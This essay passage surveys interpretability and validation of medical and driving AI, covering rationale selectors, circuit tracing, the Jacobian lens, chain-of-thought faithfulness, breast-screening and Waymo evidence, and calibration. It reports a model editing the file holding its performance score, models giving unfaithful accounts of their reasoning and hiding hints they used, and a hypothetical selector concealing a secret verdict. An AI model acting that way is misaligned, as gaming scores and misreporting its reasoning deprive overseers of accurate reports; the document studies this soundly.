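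An eye doctor can compare the map with the scan and see, for example, that the network has mistaken a shadow for fluid. The map could carry hidden information too, but the first network learned from maps that people had drawn by hand, so its training did not reward adding any. The separation also helped when the researchers switched to a different scanner. The system's error rate on the new scanner was about 47%, and retraining only the first network reduced it to about 3%. Still, the second step is a deep network, so the doctor can check the map but not how it led to the recommendation.

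### Text models that select their evidence

In a popular design for text, a selector picks out a few words, called the rationale, and passes only those words to a classifier. Because the classifier receives nothing else, the design appears to guarantee that the rationale is a faithful explanation.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the selector contains a black box that has already decided whether a film review is positive. If the verdict is positive, the selector passes on the first word of the review, and otherwise it passes on the first two. The classifier only has to count the words to be as accurate as the black box, and the rationale is worthless. This would look odd to a user, but the selector could instead pass on the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the verdict.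 That explanation would look excellent, even though the black box had still made the decision without the user seeing how.

One proposed safeguard is to train the selector to pick all the relevant evidence. Zheng and colleagues reply that such a selector could still include the secret signal, and that the extra words would make it harder to notice.

They also tested two real models of this type on film reviews, replacing one word at a time with a synonym, such as "narrative" for "story". They counted only cases where the predicted rating stayed the same. The selected words changed after 34% of the replacements in the more accurate model and 23% in the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to sentences and got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give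 40.

These results show that the selectors are unstable and hard to predict, but not that either model contained a hidden verdict. Zheng and colleagues constructed that scenario, and it remains only a possibility. Their main point, that the rationale explains only the last step if nobody understands why the selector picked those words, holds either way.

### What counts as inherently interpretable

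The same objection applies to prototype networks and concept bottlenecks for images, because people can read their last step but their first step is an ordinary deep network. An additive model of age and blood pressure avoids the objection because it has no hidden first step. Yet researchers use one label for all of them. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort such networks into five families by the form their explanations take: feature attributions, readable functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. They require the network's own structure to produce the explanation at the same time as the prediction. They also warn that a special structure is not enough, because without further constraints the network's internal values may reflect accidental correlations.

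In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a stricter test. Anyone who claims that a model is inherently explainable has to divide it into parts, state what each part does, and give evidence for each statement. They then have to do the same for the way the parts combine, until the explanation covers the whole model. The evidence can be a mathematical proof or an experiment, such as removing a part and observing what changes. The intended audience also has to understand the explanation. Passing the test is sufficient for a model to count as inherently explainable, but not necessary, so a model that fails might still be explainable.

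Merry and colleagues applied this approach to PREDICT, a formula for the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 inputs and three interaction terms. They wrote one statement for each input (an extra year of age raises the risk by about 7% to 8%), four for groups of inputs, and one for the whole formula. A regression with 10,000 inputs would probably be too large to explain this way. Each weight is easy to explain, but a reader learns almost nothing from "all 10,000 add up" unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups. This seems right, and it means that a simple type of model can still be hard to understand. Merry and colleagues also point out that a fully explained model can still be wrong about the world.

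Their argument that densely connected networks fail is weaker. They calculate that a network with 37 nodes and 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, too many to search for meaningful parts. But the regression with 10,000 inputs has far more subsets, and nobody needs to search them to explain each weight. The number of subsets rules out blind search, but a better method might still find the parts. Merry and colleagues allow for this when they say that the limit of what people can explain is an empirical matter.

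## The case for reading a model's internal computation and written reasoning

Nobody knows how to build a score sheet or an additive model that can answer a doctor's question in plain English. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can, but the AI company Anthropic says in its blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that even developers don't understand how these models do most of what they do. To explain such a model without replacing it, researchers can trace its internal computation or have it write out its reasons.

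The best argument for tracing is that ordinary experiments on a model only find problems that somebody already suspects. Cropping the ruler out of the mole photograph helps only if someone has thought of the ruler, and the pneumonia team worried about patterns that nobody had thought of. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, so they want a tool that lets people look inside a model with few assumptions and discover things they didn't expect.

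Written reasons have a more practical appeal. They can come with every answer, cost little, and use words that doctors already understand.

### Turning activity into named features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with ordinary nodes. Because of superposition, many of these nodes respond to several unrelated things.

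A sparse dictionary is a long list of features that together reproduce what the nodes do, with only a few features active at any one time. The earlier example of superposition packed two findings into one number, h = a − b. A dictionary for that number needs two features, ReLU(h) for a and ReLU(−h) for b, and it rebuilds the number by subtracting one from the other:

h = ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h)

A number with no clear meaning has become two features that each stand for one finding.

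In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so a program has to learn them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to imitate the MLP layers of the first. The training minimizes

error of the imitation + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty for a feature rises with its activity and then levels off, so a very active feature incurs hardly more penalty than a fairly active one. This favors describing each piece of text with a few features and leaving the rest at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation.

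The largest dictionary they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 are active at each token, and the imitation has an error of 21.7%. The researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. This takes judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active.

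### Linking the features

To trace one answer, the researchers put the dictionary's features in place of the MLP layers. They add a correction wherever the imitation is off, and they hold the attention layers to the pattern they had on this particular text. The resulting model gives exactly the original output. It also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, much as a ReLU network becomes linear once we know which nodes are on. The effect is then a simple product:

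effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows, running from the words of the prompt to the next token of the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows that matter least. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours.

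An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which could reach the same output by a different route from the original. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features inside that model.

### The preeclampsia case

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", and its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

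The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but features for it were active inside the model. According to the graph, the features for pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by those for high blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine. A weaker set of features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause this kind of pain.

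The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for the related symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped produce the first answer, because the new answer fits the other diagnosis in the graph. Merely damaging the model would have been more likely to produce a random answer. The intervention was fairly drastic, though. The researchers usually suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which goes further than switching them off.

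Much of the computation stayed unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagram a partial account but don't quantify what it leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues measured this for a graph of a different prompt, made with a smaller dictionary. In that graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from the correction terms, which nobody can interpret. That percentage could be higher or lower for the medical case.

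The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. This makes it nearly useless for some questions. When the researchers asked what year the Second World War ended and gave three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had found that option. Many medical exam questions are also multiple choice.

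Lindsey and colleagues picked the preeclampsia case because their method worked on it, and they describe it as a textbook case. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In another case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and listed its reasons, including the danger of a heart attack. In the graph, the features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed that diagnosis against heart failure, and a doctor who read only the list of reasons would not have known about this doubt.

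### Reading words from inside the model

A newer technique avoids both the dictionary and the naming by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a given token, either immediately or later in the text. They measure how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the final layer, and average this over a thousand texts. The averages form a table of slopes, J. For internal activity h, the formula is

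token scores = softmax( W · norm(J·h) )

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position. The researchers call the technique the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

The researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment on 50 questions that need an unstated middle step. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on two larger models.

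These word patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, so most of it remains unread. The readable part seems to matter a lot for reasoning in steps. In another test, on 90 questions, the researchers built a pattern for the middle step without using the lens and split it into a readable and an unreadable part. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger unreadable part. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the swapped step from reappearing in the readable part.

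Other tasks don't depend on these words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers didn't test whether a diagnosis can work like the continuation, as a well-practised response to familiar symptoms. If it can, the list of words might look sensible without having affected the diagnosis.

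The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, which probably excludes many medical terms, although the researchers describe extensions for longer ones. In a broader experiment with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. Number words were among the failures, which is a weakness because doctors would want to see how a model handled doses and lab values.

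One promising medical example comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research. A user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realize the danger. The words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the lens as the model processed the message, before it wrote anything. All these results come from Anthropic's work on its own models, but the company has released the code and a demonstration on openly available models, so others can check the technique.

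### Explanations in a person's words

Work on machines that explain themselves in ordinary sentences began with a more modest aim than faithfulness. When Ehsan and colleagues built their *Frogger* system in 2017, they said its explanations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They hoped people without technical training would find such explanations natural and feel more confident working with a robot.

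The researchers tested this on 53 people with a disguised version of the game. The viewers had to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to bring them food. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves but explained them differently. More viewers ranked the robot with human-like reasons first than either of the others. One viewer felt able to get into its mind, and another compared it to a friend. But the network that wrote the reasons had received no information about how the robot chose its moves, so any insight the viewers gained was into the thinking of the twelve people whose remarks the researchers had collected.

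A medical system from the University of Pisa has a similar gap. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026), a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts diabetes. A separate language model receives the same patient data, looks up medical reference texts, and produces its own prediction and explanation. The system shows this explanation only if the two predictions agree, which they did for 82% of the test patients.

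This check removes explanations that contradict the forest's prediction. If both models make the same mistake, the doctor still receives an explanation for the wrong diagnosis. Even when the prediction is right, the explanation may not be faithful, because the two models can predict diabetes for different reasons. The forest might have relied on age and the language model on blood sugar. The paper also describes a version in which the language model rewrites LIME scores for the forest's prediction. That version at least starts from information about the forest, though it can be no more faithful than the scores.

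### Reasoning written before the answer

Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike in the *Frogger* system, this reasoning can affect the answer, because a language model processes everything it has written so far each time it produces another token. If a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally, the intermediate results have to appear in the text. This is the strongest reason to think written reasoning can be more than a rationalization.

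Doctors can check a model's written reasoning against what they know, which could help them catch a factual mistake or an overlooked symptom. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that asked a language model to reason as clinicians do, for example by listing possible diagnoses and narrowing them down. They found that GPT-4 could imitate this style without becoming less accurate. But the experiment doesn't show that the written steps led to the diagnosis.

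In a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish several ways to evaluate a model's reasoning. Researchers can score the final answer, assess the written rationale, examine the model's internal mechanisms, or question the model interactively. An expert who assesses only the rationale is judging its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

Some driving models also produce written reasons. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) generates a short one together with a planned path for the car. Nvidia reported that the model's planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that produced only the path. Further training improved a measure of agreement between the reason and the path by 37%.

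If a single network had been driving in Tempe, a log of such reasons would have given investigators a starting point, because "slowing for a pedestrian" and "keeping speed behind a vehicle" would have pointed to different faults. But a high agreement score only means that the sentence fits the manoeuvre, as the *Frogger* sentences usually fitted the frog's moves. It doesn't show that the network acted for the stated reason.

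### Testing with a hint

A common test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question. Researchers first ask the question without the hint, then ask it again with a line such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

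These figures don't show that the rest of the reasoning was false. The test covers one influence that the researchers chose, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the model could adopt the hinted answer without working anything out. Still, the omission would be serious in a hospital. Referral letters often name a suspected diagnosis. If a letter says "probable melanoma" and the model gives the same diagnosis, citing the irregular border without mentioning the letter, the dermatologist would take this as an independent second opinion even though the letter had partly influenced it.

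### Checking the words against the computation

Tracing can show what a written explanation leaves out or gets wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The attribution graph showed a different method, with two calculations running in parallel. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another group used only the last digits, and linked a 6 and a 9 to a sum ending in 5. The model combined "near 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95. The graph showed no sign of the carrying that the model had described.

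Nobody could have caught this mismatch by reading the explanation, because its arithmetic is correct and gives the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate its training text, in which people describe the method they were taught at school. Ehsan and colleagues set out to build a system that explains itself in much the same way.

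The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the example is weak evidence about reasoning written beforehand. To study that kind of reasoning, Lindsey and colleagues compared two other problems. One required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that the model used the square root of 64, as it had written. The other required multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5.

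When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", the model's output moved away from 0.8. When they varied the answer the user suggested, the written reasoning for the cosine problem always ended at that answer, but the model still reached the correct answer to the square root problem every time, despite some second-guessing.

Varying the suggestion requires no access to the model's internals, so a hospital could do it with a commercial product and would see that the model had followed the suggestion. The graph also showed the backward division, but it could not show why the model used the suggestion at all, because that depends on attention.

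The Jacobian lens can also show things that don't appear in the output. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file that contained the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values.

An investigator who catches a false explanation this way has learned something definite about that answer. Finding nothing should count as only modest evidence that a model is safe, because Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. Each graph also takes one or two hours, so a hospital could check only a small sample of its model's answers.

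## The case for relying on tested performance and stated uncertainty

Most hospitals that use a neural network will never trace its computation, and some researchers think they don't need to. Doctors prescribe a drug because patients who took it in trials did better than patients who didn't, and few doctors could explain its chemistry. These researchers would judge a network by its test results too, as regulators of medical devices already largely do. But test results describe performance across many patients, so a doctor also needs to know how uncertain the network's output is for the patient being treated.

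### Trust without understanding

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for putting accuracy before explanation in medical AI. He reasoned that doctors often succeed with treatments that studies have confirmed to work, even without a sound causal account of why (summarized in Mattioli and Pelillo 2026, *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*). He warned that demanding explanations could make systems less accurate and delay useful ones. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient's result, and that thorough validation is the better safeguard.

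*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), has nearly 50 authors, including Ghassemi. They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may come from understanding or mere familiarity, from reliance, which rests on consistent results that people can verify. They want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the system. They don't object to inherently interpretable models or to engineers using explanation tools for debugging.

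*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the most developed philosophical version of this case. People have trusted paracetamol to relieve pain for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. They trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe that the agencies approving drugs care about safety. Understanding how something works isn't enough reason to trust it either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for ranking kidney patients that weighs all the right factors but shouldn't be trusted, because it also penalizes anyone who drives a red sports car.

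Their main argument depends on distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. In their example, a man donates blood because he wants a free test for a disease he may have caught. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

Post-hoc explanations are meant to give a model's motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues think they usually fail. People can still give normative reasons without examining the model's internals. Suppose Tom asks why he is low in the kidney queue. The hospital could compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of life with those of the other patients, and show that race played no part. If the program had put 50 older, sicker white patients ahead of 50 younger,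 healthier Black patients, the hospital could hardly justify the queue, whatever had happened inside the program. Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should concern the process, the outcomes or both, but they insist that people should do the moral reasoning.

This works well for allocating kidneys, where the dispute is about who deserves what, but less well for a diagnosis. Acting on a diagnosis is justified when it is probably true, and showing that takes evidence that the model is reliable for patients like this one. Babic and colleagues compare their approach to an appeals court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and ignores what really moved the judge, unless there is evidence that the judge took a bribe. A melanoma score that depends on a ruler in the photograph seems close enough to a bribe to warrant the same exception.

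The sports car example raises a similar difficulty. People can reject that rule because they can read it, but they might never find it in a black box. Babic and colleagues themselves favour simple models where developers can build them, but they object that such models rarely cope with images or text.

Paracetamol is also an easier case than a neural network because the tablet is chemically the same in every hospital. A network's accuracy can vary between X-ray machines, and its supplier can replace it with a new version. Other philosophers object to London's argument itself. Mattioli and Pelillo report that Christian Herzog thinks trust also requires justification, transparency and accountability, and that Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to offer causal hypotheses that researchers can test.

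### The MASAI trial

The strongest medical evidence for this position comes from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or AI-supported screening. The AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

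The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. The expert-panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a later analysis in which the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, and radiologists with AI did 44% less reading.

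Finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *The Lancet* published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The raw counts below come from the journal's press release, which ecancer carried as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

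| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, a difference of 11 women that chance could easily explain (p = 0.41), though the press release announced it as a reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. So the trial showed that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure and took far less of the radiologists' time.

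The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so without AI, most of the extra cancers would have appeared more than two years later, or never. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, since women in the AI group should have fewer cancers then if AI mostly found them early. Deaths would be the best measure, but they take so long to assess that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute, as lead researcher Kristina Lång explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish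 trial finds*.

The system was useful even though it gave the radiologists only a score and some marks on the image, without reasons. They could still check its output, since at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram and could judge the marked areas. The trial also had no group that received explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped.

### Waymo's crash record

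Driverless cars have driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers, though nobody has randomly assigned people to them. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most independent study of their safety. It compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 and, in July 2026, was still a preprint submitted to a journal.

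Crash records for human drivers and driverless cars are hard to compare. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people fail to report about half of all crashes, whereas driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. To make the records comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

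Waymo's cars had about 1.3 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, or about 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91% lower. The comparison left out freeways, where Waymo did not operate during the study period.

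Peer-reviewed studies support the same conclusion, but Waymo's own researchers produced the largest of them. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Human Progress, they found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Another comparison used insurance claims, which come from the people who suffered the damage and so depend less on Waymo's reports. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's running count, which no journal has reviewed, shows 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles,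 against 0.21 for human drivers.

Injury figures overstate how safely driverless cars drive, because the cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless-car crashes involved a car with no passengers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The 68% figure is less affected because it counts crashes rather than injuries.

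Jang also found a reason to be careful with the companies' written accounts. A language model was used to identify from them which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang attributes the mismatch to the model's reliance on how the companies had framed the events.

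Even with these reservations, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets they serve is strong, and none of it required anyone to explain a steering decision. The evidence doesn't extend to other companies, which don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside can work out how often their cars crash.

### What averages leave out

The main objection is that a good average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. The Waymo figure of 68% combines 76% in Phoenix with 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but this is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, in which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes. In MASAI, the advantage in finding cancers held across ages and breast densities but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.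 The researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the system worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Failures hidden by an average can be dangerous, since the pneumonia model could have predicted deaths well on average while sending asthmatics home.

Tests also cover only the conditions in which they were run, and a system can do much worse in others, as the COVID-19 networks did on X-rays from elsewhere. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. Kalyan Sivasailam, who heads an Indian radiology AI company, says in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* that India has no organized national screening and that image quality varies dramatically between hospitals. He thinks a system would need testing on the machines India has.

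Rare disasters are difficult to test for at all. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the most that a statistician can say with 95% confidence is that its rate is below about

3 / n

If a model makes no fatal errors in 1,000 patients, its true fatal error rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it was safer. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), but its software and territory changed over that time.

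Supporters of testing reply that it should not stop at one trial. Hospitals can keep monitoring a system, and researchers can run new trials in new places. Lång herself asks for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt AI. This is how medicine handles drugs, and it would eventually reveal many of the failures a first trial misses.

Monitoring is slow, and it needs data that often don't exist. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and MASAI's final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. By then the supplier had released a new version of the software. For cars, IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". *Rise of the machines* adds that sorting crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Monitoring also finds a fault only after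 it has affected someone, and only if somebody has counted the affected group separately.

### Why a raw score is a poor measure of confidence

A model that could flag unfamiliar cases would reduce this danger, because a doctor could take over before harm occurred. Ong and Gupta therefore count stated uncertainty as part of rationalizability.

An ordinary neural network can become more confident as cases become less like its training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, and the outermost regions extend without limit. Suppose that in one of these the log-odds of a disease are −3 + 2x, where x is a blood measurement that ranged from 0 to 2 in the training data. The predicted risk is 27% at x = 1 and 73% at x = 2. If a faulty machine reports x = 10, the log-odds are 17 and the predicted risk is more than 99.9999%, so the model is more confident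 about this false reading than about any patient in the training data.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80% should have pneumonia. Developers can check this by sorting test cases into groups with similar stated probabilities and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |average stated probability − share correct|

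Suppose a model makes 200 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 150 right, and makes 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. The first group contains two-thirds of the predictions, so the calibration error is ⅔ × 15 = 10 percentage points.

One common repair is temperature scaling. A network usually turns its final scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, and developers can divide every score by a constant T before that step:

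pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two diagnoses score 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95% when T = 1 and 82% when T = 2. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of cases set aside for this purpose. The order of the diagnoses doesn't change, so the model's accuracy stays the same, but its probabilities are less overconfident.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, so a model that gave every patient an 11% risk would be perfectly calibrated on those data but wouldn't help a doctor choose whom to admit. Calibration also doesn't solve the problem of the faulty blood machine. With T = 2, the log-odds at x = 10 fall from 17 to 8.5, which is still a risk of 99.98%.

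### Dropout sampling and ensembles

Another approach is to get several predictions for the same patient. Ong and Gupta point to two papers from 2016 by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who found a simple way to do this with a single network. Many developers already used dropout, which switches off a random selection of nodes at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They normally turned it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same input through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, and they showed that the spread of the outputs approximates the uncertainty that a full statistical treatment of the weights would give.

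Suppose five runs for one patient give probabilities of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and five runs for another give 0.10, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Both average 0.60. The first patient's results are all close to 0.60, which indicates that the evidence is ambiguous, and a doctor might order another test. The second patient's results vary widely, which suggests that the training data contained few similar patients. A single score of 0.60 would hide this difference. The spread also depends on how many nodes the developers choose to switch off, so it only indirectly measures uncertainty caused by limited training data.

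An ensemble does the same thing with separately trained networks, for example five that started from different random weights. The five should agree where the training data determine the answer. They are more likely to differ on unfamiliar inputs, because training did not constrain them to give the same output there. Using five networks requires about five times as much computing as using one, both in training and in use.

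Neither method reliably exposes a shortcut. Five networks trained on the same COVID-19 X-rays could all learn to recognize the letters in the corner and then agree confidently for the same bad reason. Agreement may therefore only mean that all the networks had the same flawed data, though disagreement is still a good reason to be careful.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. It works with any model. Suppose a hospital wants its lists to include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. It takes 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developers did not use in training. For each one it computes

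score = 1 − probability the model gave to the true diagnosis

A high score means that the truth would have surprised the model. The hospital sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes number

k = (n + 1) × 0.90 = 100 × 0.90 = 90

rounding up when the result is not a whole number. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.70. For every new patient, the hospital then lists each diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.70, which means each diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

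| Probabilities for diagnoses A, B and C | List |
|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | A |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | A and B |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | A, B and C |

A longer list of diagnoses means the model is less sure. But if the model gave four diagnoses a probability of 0.25 each, the list would be empty, and a hospital should then get a human opinion.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score among those of the 99 others. If all 100 patients come from the same population in no special order, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no higher than the hospital's cut-off and the true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces longer lists.

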